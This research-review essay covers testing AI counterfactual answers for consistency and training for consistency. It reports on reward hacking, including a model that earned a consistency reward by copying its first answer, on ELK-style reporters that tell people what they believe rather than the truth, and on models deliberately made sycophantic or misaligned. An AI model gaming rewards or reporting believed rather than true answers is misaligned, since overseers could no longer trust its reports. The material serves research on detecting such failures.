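In every session, the AI did not account for how ill the patient was likely to have been. It still passed the composition test, because all its answers came from the same mistaken picture of the case. Answers that all come from one structural causal model pass every test built on the axioms, however false the model is.

### Why a false model never breaks a rule

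Suppose an AI calculates all its answers from one structural causal model without feedback. Every equation in the model may be wrong.

1. Given a unit, the equations determine what each variable would be under every setting.
2. The axioms are sound, so these values satisfy composition, effectiveness and reversibility. The soundness proof that Halpern gives relies on the values solving one set of equations. It does not matter whether those equations describe the world.
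3. If the AI doesn't know which unit it faces, it can give each unit a probability and add up the probabilities of the units in which a statement is true. All its answers then come from a single distribution, so they are coherent.

Asking more questions cannot help, because the argument covers every question about the model's variables. In the previous section's error decomposition, the part that a tester can calculate is zero, however large the rest is.

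The model must give the events recorded in the patient's chart a nonzero probability. If its equations make those events impossible, no units remain for the AI to average over, and its answers will conflict with the chart. But a false model can easily meet this requirement.

### A model that reverses the drug's effect

In one false model of the drug, N is 1 for five patients in eight, T is 1 for the four in five who tolerate the drug, C is 1 for the one in ten who has a complication, and the three variables are independent.

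```
X := N
W := 1 if X = 0 or T = 1, otherwise 0
Y := 1 if W = 1 and C = 0, otherwise 0
```

In this model, doctors give the drug at random. Blood pressure falls on its own in every patient who doesn't take the drug, and the drug prevents that fall in one patient in five, so its only effect is harmful.

The false model nevertheless reproduces the records of the original drug model exactly. In both, 250 of 400 patients take the drug, pressure falls in 200 of them, and 180 recover. The other 150 don't take it, pressure falls in all of them, and 135 recover. If the charts leave out how severe each illness was, nobody can use them to tell which model is correct. An AI could arrive at the false one by mistaking the difference between treated and untreated patients for the drug's effect.

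| Question | Right answer | False model |
|---|---|---|
| What share would recover if everyone took the drug? | 79% | 72% |
| What share would recover if nobody took it? | 45% | 90% |
| A patient took it, their pressure fell and they recovered. Would they have recovered without it? | 25% | 100% |
| A patient took it, their pressure stayed high and they stayed ill. Would they have recovered without it? | 0% | 90% |

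The last patient was severely ill and did not respond to the drug, so withholding it would have changed nothing. The AI instead attributes the patient's illness to the drug, with 90% confidence.

The composition formula from the previous section doesn't detect this error. According to the false model, the patient's pressure would certainly have been normal without the drug, and the patient would have recovered with probability 0.9 if it was normal and 0 if it was high. Together these give a 0.9 chance of recovery, which matches the model's direct answer. In the correct answers, the probability of normal pressure is 0 and the other two probabilities are the same, so the chance of recovery is 0, which also matches the correct direct answer. For the patient who recovered, the false model's answers to the seven questions A to G are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, which satisfy all four rules.

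The mistake can also be in the opposite direction. In the drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, people who take the drug survive more than twice as often as those who don't, yet giving it to everyone would reduce survival from 40% to 25%.

### What a trial rules out

A randomised trial would refute the false model of our drug, because 79% of patients would recover with the drug and 45% without it. An AI that accepts the trial's results also has to change its answers about quantities the trial did not measure.

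If the trial's patients resemble the hospital's and 45% recover without the drug, then 180 of 400 hospital patients would recover without it. The records show that 135 of these did not take the drug and recovered, so only 45 of the 250 patients who took it would have recovered without it. Even if all 45 are among the 180 who took the drug and recovered, a patient in that group had at most a 25% chance of recovering without it (45 in 180). The false model gave 100%.

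The other patient's answer is harder to correct. Pressure stayed high in 50 of the patients who took the drug, and all 45 could be among those 50, which would again give 90%. But then none of the 45 would be among the patients who recovered, so the answer for that group would have to be 0%. The AI can keep one of its two wrong answers only by changing the other to the opposite extreme. If the tester also knows that the drug never prevents a recovery, all 45 must be among the patients who recovered, and both answers are then exactly right.

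The same arithmetic gives wrong results when the facts are wrong. If the trial had wrongly reported 40% instead of 45%, the arithmetic would have limited the first patient's chance to at most 25 in 180, or 14%, making the correct answer of 25% look impossible.

### Two models that agree with every trial

Some false models can't be ruled out by any trial. Rovai gives two models of a drug. In both, 70% of patients recover with the drug and 50% recover without it. In one model, the drug never harms anyone. In the other, whether a patient would recover without the drug is independent of whether they would recover with it.

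| | Drug never harms | Independent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Helped | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Harmed | 0 | 0.15 |
| Never recovers | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Recovers if treated (always + helped) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Recovers if untreated (always + harmed) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A treated patient who recovered needed the drug (helped ÷ 0.70) | 0.29 | 0.50 |

At least one of the two models is false, but an AI could answer from either without breaking a rule or contradicting the trial.

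You can turn the first model into the second by pairing some patients who always recover with an equal number who never do, and swapping their outcomes without the drug. The first patient in each pair then recovers only with the drug, and the second only without it. The recovery rates with and without the drug stay the same. Pairing 15% of all patients with another 15% turns the first column into the second. Pairing 30% with another 30% raises the last row to 0.71.

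Where the true value falls in this range can decide a lawsuit. Pearl notes in *Probabilities of causation* that courts commonly find for the plaintiff if the defendant's action was more probably than not the cause of the damage. Suppose that 70% of people exposed to a chemical fall ill, compared with 50% of those not exposed. The probability that exposure was necessary for a given plaintiff's illness could be as low as 0.29, too low for the plaintiff to win, or as high as 0.71, which would be enough.

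Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are normal. They treat forecasts, interventions and counterfactuals as three layers of questions. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers models with finitely many variables and no feedback. For almost every such model, and for each of the upper two layers, another model gives the same answers to all questions in the lower layers but a different answer to some question in that layer. "Almost" here means that a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The false model with the harmful drug illustrates the gap between the first two layers, and Rovai's pair illustrates the gap between the second and third. The proof for the upper gap uses a swap like the one above, applied to a small share of units.

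There are exceptions, such as when everyone recovers with a drug and nobody recovers without it. Every patient is then of the helped type, and the trial leaves nothing about recovery open. Experiments can also reveal some counterfactual probabilities despite the theorem, and Shpitser and Pearl's *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* works out exactly which ones. Extra assumptions can settle what experiments leave open. For instance, someone who knows that the drug harms nobody can rule out the second column of the table.

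Even knowing some counterfactuals may not settle others. In the earlier example of three drugs, the answers for each drug and each pair allow the share of people whom all three would cure to be anywhere between zero and a quarter. An AI could therefore be consistent and right about every drug and every pair, but wrong about the three together.

### Whether training favours the truth

These results show that consistent false models exist, but not that AI systems learn them. Potash found that answers could agree with each other and share the same error, which suggests that AI systems do learn such models in limited ways. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training on text favours correct answers.

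The experiment used small transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the experiment, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

Krestnikov then measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have written. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

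| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The largest model preferred correct solutions to random errors, but no model preferred them to errors that followed one rule. The scores just below 50% don't show a preference for the false rule either, because its solutions were slightly shorter on average and shorter strings tend to get more probability. The small models' low scores in the first column come partly from these models assigning some probability to strings that weren't in their training data. On a second set of problems, the preference over random errors appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more, and at 86 million it was almost the same, at 59.4%.

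Comparing the correct solution with only one wrong solution would have exaggerated the preference. If an error can take ten forms, a model that copies frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct solution is more likely than any single wrong one. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution only with the error in the training text, the largest model's score rose from 59.0% to 77.6%.

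Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. Krestnikov also tried errors that looked varied but were predictable from one digit in the problem. The correct solution's share then fell to 43–45%, compared with 54–57% for random errors. This might mean that the models had shifted towards the false system, or only that they were less sure of the correct answer. The 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution more probability than the error that the digit selected.

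The one exception to the main result was a rule that added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the other steps correct. It lost to the correct solutions even though it was a single rule. At 86 million parameters, the correct share was 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it is unclear which false rules survive training. The models are far smaller than commercial ones, nearly all the text is formal mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems.

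A false rule that a model applies uniformly can also fail a consistency test. Suppose an AI adds 1 to every product. It would answer that 2 × 3 is 7 and 2 × 4 is 9, which add up to 16, but that 2 × 7 is 15. The two totals should match because 3 + 4 is 7. Answers computed from a false structural causal model, by contrast, always satisfy the axioms. Krestnikov's result suggests that learning to predict text does not reliably remove falsehoods that follow a rule, but it does not show that the remaining falsehoods would pass every consistency test.

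### Reporting what a human would believe

An AI might also give consistent false answers even though it contains the information needed for true ones. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some predicted futures look good on camera but are bad in reality, and the model may contain the information needed to tell the difference. They ask how to train a system to report that information.

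Suppose developers train a reporter on questions that people have answered, using cases simple enough for people to get right. One possible reporter translates the prediction model's internal information into answers. Another works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. The two give the same answers on all the training cases and differ only on cases that would mislead a person. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* concludes that, if the training answers contain no mistakes, the AI has no reason to tell people the truth rather than what they think is true.

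In the drug example, doctors who had seen only the records might all believe the false model. A reporter that predicted their beliefs would say that the recovered patient would certainly have recovered without the drug. If the doctors' beliefs are consistent with each other, the reporter's answers will be too.

People often contradict themselves, so a reporter that copied them exactly would fail some tests. But a reporter could instead answer from a more consistent version of their beliefs. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that picks one possible world that fits the observations and that a human would think likely. If that world corresponds to a single unit in a structural causal model, the reporter's answers satisfy all three axioms, even if that world is not the actual one.

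The argument shows that the training answers allow such a reporter, not that training would produce one. A commenter on the forum post *article review discovering latent knowledge burns ye et al* objects to the inference that training will select a behaviour because it would earn full reward. The commenter argues that rewards strengthen whatever computations the model was using when it received them, which aren't necessarily the ones that would exploit every mistake in the rewards.

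### Looking for knowledge inside a model

If a model's stated answers may differ from what it has worked out, a tester could try to read the information from the model's internal activity. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used a consistency rule for this. They gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded its internal activity. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that turns this activity into a probability that the answer is correct. With p for "yes" and q for "no", the probe had to minimise

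```
(p + q − 1)²  +  min(p, q)²
```

The first term enforces the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 50% to everything. On a range of yes/no questions, the resulting probes were often more accurate than the models' own answers, although the researchers trained them without using correct answers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* why the rule cannot identify knowledge. A probe can give p = 1 and q = 0 for every question that has some yes/no property, such as mentioning a hospital, and p = 0 and q = 1 for every question that doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question, which is a perfect score. The property could be that the correct answer is yes, that the correct answer is no, or that most doctors believe the answer is yes. In their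 experiments, Farquhar and colleagues added a fictional character's opinion to the questions, and the probes often picked out that opinion instead of the right answer.

More rules would eliminate many of these properties. For example, "mentions a hospital" fails if the probe must also answer yes to "P and Q" exactly when it answers yes to both P and Q. But "true according to the false drug model" satisfies every such rule, for the same reason that the model's stated answers do.

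In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito and colleagues (2024) made probes less sensitive to irrelevant features by adjusting for groups of similar internal activity. They acknowledge that this doesn't separate what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know, the distinction that matters for a reporter of human beliefs.

### Whether lies are harder to keep consistent

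Fluri and colleagues suggest using consistency tests to detect dishonest answers, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. They don't test this assumption, but there is a plausible argument for it.

Suppose an AI has the correct drug model but says that the patient who recovered would certainly have recovered without the drug. To stay consistent, it also has to say that the patient's pressure would have been normal without the drug, although the right probability is 25%. If the tester asks about all 180 patients with the same history, it has to say that they would all have recovered anyway. With the 135 who recovered untreated, its answers imply that at least 315 of 400 patients, or 79%, would recover without the drug, so it also has to deny the trial's published figure of 45%.

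This argument assumes that the AI has the right answers but lies on only some questions, and that it can't easily tell what else the tester has asked, for example because each question has its own session. If the AI has an independent 5% chance of failing to adjust each linked answer, it stays consistent over 10 answers about 60% of the time, but over 50 answers only about 8%. So a large set of linked questions makes it hard for an AI that invents its lies one at a time to stay consistent. Unrelated questions don't help, because the lie doesn't require changing their answers.

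But honest AIs make mistakes too. An honest AI that miscalculated 5% of its answers would fail just as often as the liar, so the failures would not distinguish the two. Inconsistency is evidence of lying only if the liar makes mistakes more often than an honest AI would on the same questions.

An AI that answers everything from one false model has no reason to contradict itself more often than an honest AI. It solves its equations just as an honest AI would, without having to compare each answer with the truth, alter it, and remember the change. The false model's equations may even be easier to solve. The false drug model, for example, has three background conditions, while the correct one has four. The Alignment Research Center likewise considers cases in which simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating what the prediction model has computed.

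Checking answers against known facts exposes a false model better than asking more hypothetical questions. An AI with the correct model gets the trial's results right, while one that uses the false drug model must contradict them or add exceptions to its equations. Each fact the tester can check rules out more false models. But a reporter that predicts human beliefs gives the expected answer about every fact its testers know, so checking those facts does not expose it.

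## Correcting or training a model by its inconsistencies

A violation is easy to remove, because any set of answers that obeys the rule will do, including a wrong one. Making the answers more accurate at the same time is harder, because a violation doesn't show which answer to change. The methods below differ mainly in where they get that information.

### Adjusting the answers

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and moves its answers to the nearest coherent set. This never raises the total squared error if the questions are related as the tester assumed, but it can make a single answer worse. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The larger victory can't be more likely than the smaller one, and the nearest coherent answers are 45% for both.

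| True probabilities | Total squared error before | Total squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 40% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.025 |

In the bottom row, the 40% forecast was correct before the adjustment changed it. The total error still fell because the other forecast improved by more, but someone who asked only about the 1% margin got a worse answer.

Someone testing counterfactual answers sometimes knows that one of them is right. For example, the patient's chart settles question D, so the tester can set D to 1 and adjust only the other answers.

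Paleka and colleagues built the adjustment into a forecaster, which they call ArbitrageForecaster. It answers a question in three steps:

1. Write related questions, such as the opposite of the original.
2. Ask an ordinary model for a forecast on each.
3. Find the consistent forecasts that a trader would use to guarantee the largest profit against the model, and return the one for the original question.

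ArbitrageForecaster's own answers can still be inconsistent, because it writes a new set of related questions each time. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording, and 0.7 to a rewording of that rewording. ArbitrageForecaster then returns about 0.55 for the original question and 0.65 for the first rewording. Applying the procedure to its own output reduces the gap, but with pairs of questions, each round doubles the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds take 16.

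Paleka and colleagues tried up to four rounds of correction with GPT-4o-mini, using the rules for opposites, rewordings and weighted averages. The forecaster became more consistent on whichever rule it used, most of all on opposites, and could improve on opposites and rewordings together. It did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

### Using the reasoning behind the answers

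Yuan and colleagues looked for the missing information in the model's reasoning. In the election example, one forecast might rest on party politics and the other on the economy and the polls, and someone who read both could judge which to trust.

They trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to do this. It reads a set of about seven related questions, along with GPT-5.1's forecast and reasoning for each, and produces new forecasts. Its training minimised the sum of three terms with roughly equal weights:

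```
squared error against real outcomes
+ violations of the consistency rules
+ squared distance from the original forecasts
```

The rules covered opposites, lists of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and chains of events in which each implies the next. On new ForecastBench questions, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, and violations of the three rules fell by 89%, 90% and 83%, respectively. The table compares this method with simpler ones and with versions that lack one component. "Sums" combines opposites and lists.

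| Method | Brier score | Violations: sums | Violations: chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| With ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts, no training | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent point | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
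| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain in accuracy, but removing the consistency penalty did not reduce it. Seeing related questions also made little difference, since the version given ten runs of the same question was about as accurate. The gain therefore seems to come from using real outcomes to learn how to judge GPT-5.1's reasoning. The penalty was still useful because it made the forecasts much more consistent without making them less accurate.

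Simply asking a model to fix its contradictions can make its forecasts less accurate, as the bottom row shows. GPT-5.1 received its own forecasts and the rules, but not its earlier reasoning or any training. Its revised forecasts satisfied every rule but were less accurate than the originals. The geometric guarantee doesn't prevent this because it covers only a move to the nearest coherent point, and a model that reconsiders its answers can move to any other coherent point.

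A model that reads the reasoning could also help with some counterfactual answers. In the earlier composition test, one AI forgot in a single session that treated patients are more likely to have been severely ill. Its other answers took this into account, so the reasoning behind them would reveal the mistake. The AI that forgot this in every session would not mention it in any of its reasoning. Yuan and colleagues' training also used real outcomes, which counterfactual questions don't have.

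### Discarding answers that fail a check

A developer can instead keep asking until the answers agree. *Better Think Thrice* does this with its round-trip test, which it calls double counterfactual consistency. If the model's first and last answers differ, the program discards the attempt and tries again. Agreement took 3.97 attempts on average, or about 12 answers per question, since each attempt contains three answers.

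Such a filter helps only if right answers pass more often than wrong ones. Suppose 60% of a model's first answers are right. If 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones pass, then 48% of all answers are right and pass, and 16% are wrong and pass, so 75% of the answers that pass are right. But if the model repeats the same mistake each time it answers the question, 90% of the wrong answers might pass, and only 57% of the answers that pass would be right.

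*Better Think Thrice* tested the filter on school arithmetic problems to which another program had added either a condition or irrelevant information. The filter substantially improved most models' accuracy compared with asking the question directly or with two worked examples. The Qwen models were an exception on problems with irrelevant information, apparently because the worked examples showing the three-step format disrupted their usual reasoning. The filter helped them too when they received instructions without examples.

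On altered programming problems, the Llama models improved and the others got worse. On the original arithmetic problems, the filter added little or nothing to the effect of the worked examples.

These comparisons give the filter an advantage, because it uses about 12 answers where the alternatives use one. A fairer test would use the plain model's most common answer out of 12.

### Rewarding answers that pass

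The same paper used agreement between the first and last answers as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. It trained each model on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers. This did slightly better than the filter on the altered arithmetic problems.

A model can also earn this reward by learning that the last answer should equal the first. *Better Think Thrice* reports that stopping the training early is key to preventing this, and gives an example from Llama 3.2 3B trained for longer than usual. In the problem, Randolph is 55 and Sydney is 50. The answer is Randolph's age if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, and 0 otherwise. The model wrongly treated 55 as at least 63 and answered 55. It then changed the rule, failed to change it back, and answered 55 again. This earns the reward, although the right answer is 0.

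Running the three steps in separate sessions would stop the model from copying its first answer. But a model could still get full reward by ignoring every change and giving the same answer at each step, because the reward doesn't depend on the middle answer.

Penalties based on probability have similar loopholes. Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit from the linear program as a training penalty. Suppose an AI says that, for every drug, a patient would have a 0.5 probability of recovering with or without treatment, and a 0.25 probability of being helped by the drug. These answers would be correct if all four response types were equally common, so the penalty is zero whatever the drug does. Andrews therefore recommends using the penalty only alongside other training signals.

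### Training on labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, go further and train a model entirely on labels it has produced itself. Their method, internal coherence maximization, starts with a list of claims, such as "this solution is correct", and searches for true/false labels that fit together. It scores a set of labels as follows:

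```
score = α × (sum of log-probabilities of each label, given all the others)
        − (number of contradictions between labels)
```

The log-probabilities come from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. The weight α is between 20 and 50. The contradictions come from very simple rules. For example, two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct, and if reply A is better than reply B, B isn't better than A.

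1. Label eight claims at random.
2. Pick another claim, give it the label that the model finds most probable given the labels so far, and resolve any contradictions.
3. Keep the new label if the score rises. If the score falls, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
4. Repeat, returning to earlier claims as well, then train the model on the finished labels.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims about harmlessness. Two compare honesty with lying, one in each direction, and two compare writing correct code with cheating on software tests in the same way. The rules allow a set of labels that favours honesty and cheating, but the set that favours honesty and correct code scores higher, because a model trained on a lot of human writing can more easily predict that both are on the harmless side.

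The table shows how accurate Llama models were after training on labels from different sources.

| Task | The method's own labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 65.2% |
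| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | 77.0% |

The method nearly matched training on correct labels and did better than training on human labels. People guessed bloggers' gender correctly only 60% of the time, so their labels would have been a poor guide for that task.

In a larger experiment, Wen and colleagues used the method to train a reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning, and then used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on maths and code.

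The logical rules contributed less than these results might suggest. Without them, accuracy on the true-or-false task fell only moderately, but on the task of choosing the better reply, the search almost always gave every claim the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. Wen and colleagues conclude that predictability matters most, and that the rules mainly prevent such uniform labeling.

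Predictability can find only ideas that the pretrained model already connects with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which one poem mentioned the sun. They defined that poem as the better one but told the model only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing.

The labels can also be predictable but wrong. The task of judging whether answers are true uses questions about common misconceptions, so the 90.9% suggests that the truth was easier to predict than popular error on those questions. But labels calculated from the false drug model also predict one another and never contradict the rules. If most of a model's training text described the drug that way, the search could settle on those false labels.

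### A theory of why this can work

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain where the information comes from. They consider the probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers together:

```
log P(all answers) = log P(answer 1) + log P(answer 2, given answer 1)
                     + log P(answer 3, given answers 1 and 2) + ...
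```

They call this quantity coherence. It measures how likely a set of answers is, so it differs from the coherence of stated probabilities. Internal coherence maximization is a close variant that predicts each answer from all the others. Qiu and colleagues also prove that a form of debate, in which two copies of a model keep revising their arguments in response to each other, searches for sets of answers that are likely in the same sense.

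Their example concerns sauces. In 30% of cases, someone has mayonnaise with both burgers and fries. The other 70% is split equally among four combinations: mustard or another sauce on the burger, with ketchup or another sauce on the fries. Mayonnaise with both is the most likely combination, but a model that chose the most likely sauce for each food separately would never choose it, because mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries each have a 35% chance.

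The example also shows that choosing the most likely set of answers can lower the accuracy of individual answers, even when all the probabilities are correct. Mayonnaise with both has the best chance of being entirely right, but on average it gets only 0.6 of the two answers right, while mustard and ketchup get 0.7.

The main guarantee in the theory requires some correct labels. A set of answers with probability 2^(−B) takes about B bits to describe, so a set that follows a pattern the model knows has a short description. If we check N randomly chosen answers against correct labels, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy on those answers differs from the accuracy on all of them by at most

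```
√( (2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N) )
```

With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the difference is at most 23 percentage points for a set that takes 50 bits to describe, and 11 points for one that takes 10 bits. Answers with a short description are therefore less likely to fit the labelled questions by luck and fail on the rest.

The pretrained model determines which sets of answers have short descriptions. Qiu and colleagues prove that the guaranteed accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produces the right answers. For the case with no labels, they only conjecture when the search would give the same result. They also found that searching too hard for the most likely set can lock the model into a narrow range of answers, and recommend stopping early.

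### What else training for agreement changes

Training a model to agree with itself can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models that they had deliberately given one of four faults:

- *Reward hacking*: getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded.
- *Emergent misalignment*: behaving badly in general after training on one narrow kind of bad advice.
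- *Spurious correlations*: relying on a coincidence in the training data, such as a link between the word "ambiance" and a restaurant's rating.
- *Sycophancy*: agreeing with the user's mistakes, for instance that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8.

They then applied seven methods of training for consistency. In five, the model writes its own training answers, for example by choosing the draft it is most confident in or by revising a draft. The other two train the model to respond to a prompt that contains a misleading cue as it would without the cue, one by matching the answers and the other by matching the model's internal activity.

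| Fault | Runs in which it became less common, all methods | Average change when matching answers | Average change when matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani prove that drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, such as the model's confidence, makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more often faulty. Drawing more answers then makes it worse. The opposite happens if higher-scoring answers are less often faulty. For example, suppose half of all answers score high and 60% of those are sycophantic, compared with 40% of the rest. A single answer is sycophantic half the time. With three draws, at least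 one scores high 7 times in 8, so the chosen answer is sycophantic 57.5% of the time.

In the experiments, though, this condition explained little. For most combinations of method and fault, the share of faulty answers varied by less than 10 points between low and high scores. In a test on reward hacking, drawing a single answer, which involves no selection, worked about as well as drawing several. Africa and Mani think the main cause is the change in the kind of text the model trains on. Simply training models on their own answers also reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. It did not increase sycophancy, so selecting or revising answers may matter more for that fault. The pattern was the same as in the main experiment when a separate reward model chose the answers, which suggests that some of these effects are not specific to consistency.

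Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a stable habit. Sycophantic replies all followed much the same template of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. The effect of consistency training also depended on the starting model. It raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in pretrained Llama models but barely changed it in versions already trained to follow instructions. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with the method that matches internal activity, but they started with models that were not usually sycophantic.

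The average score for complying with harmful requests also rose, from 0.003 to 0.113, a side effect unrelated to the four faults. It rose in 489 of the 494 runs that measured it. The researchers created the four faults themselves, so faults that arise in ordinary training may respond differently.

None of the seven methods used the axioms of counterfactual logic, but any training that rewards agreement can reinforce errors a model makes in most sessions. Suppose an AI fails to account for treated patients having been more severely ill in 30% of sessions. The majority of three independent answers then makes this mistake only 22% of the time, so training on majority answers should make it less common. If the AI makes the mistake in 70% of sessions, the majority is wrong 78% of the time, and the same training would make the mistake more common.

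### Keeping some checks out of training

A check is less useful as a test once developers have used it in training. If 90% of accurate models and 30% of inaccurate ones pass a check, for example, a pass triples the odds that a model is accurate. If training on the check raises those shares to 99% and 95%, a pass raises the odds by only about 4%. A failure still proves an error, but failures will be rare.

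The same applies to filtering. If a program discards every answer that fails the round-trip test, all the answers that users see will pass it, whether or not they are accurate. The tester should ask how many answers the program discarded, or use a different test.

Developers should therefore keep some rules, cases and wordings out of training. In the drug example, they could train on composition and then test reversibility, with new patients and differently worded questions. Reversibility follows from composition in a causal model without feedback, so an AI that had learned to respect composition should pass. If it fails, it has probably learned only to answer the kind of question it was trained on.

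Of the experiments above, only the one by Paleka and colleagues tested this directly. They measured ArbitrageForecaster on rules it had not used and found that the improvement did not reliably carry over. Yuan and colleagues used new questions but the same three kinds of rule, so their results don't show whether their model would be more consistent on other kinds.

Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing the checks at random for each training question, because they expect that a model without a consistent picture of the world would struggle to pass many kinds at once. Both they and Andrews also suggest using a second model to look for checks that the first will fail. Neither paper tested these ideas.

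Training on real outcomes avoids the problem because it doesn't use any of the consistency checks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained a small model this way and found that the model matched much larger commercial ones. The model's calibration also improved on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. Andrews reports a fall in arbitrage violations, which is good evidence of a real improvement because the training never rewarded consistency. Yuan and colleagues' version without a consistency penalty supports the same conclusion, with about half as many violations of the rules about sums, although that model saw the related questions together.

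Counterfactual questions have no outcomes to train on. The nearest substitutes are simulations and randomised trials, but no one knows whether training on either would make an AI's answers about individual patients more accurate. Developers should also keep some trial results out of training, because consistency checks won't detect an AI that answers from a false model, even if those checks were kept out of training too.
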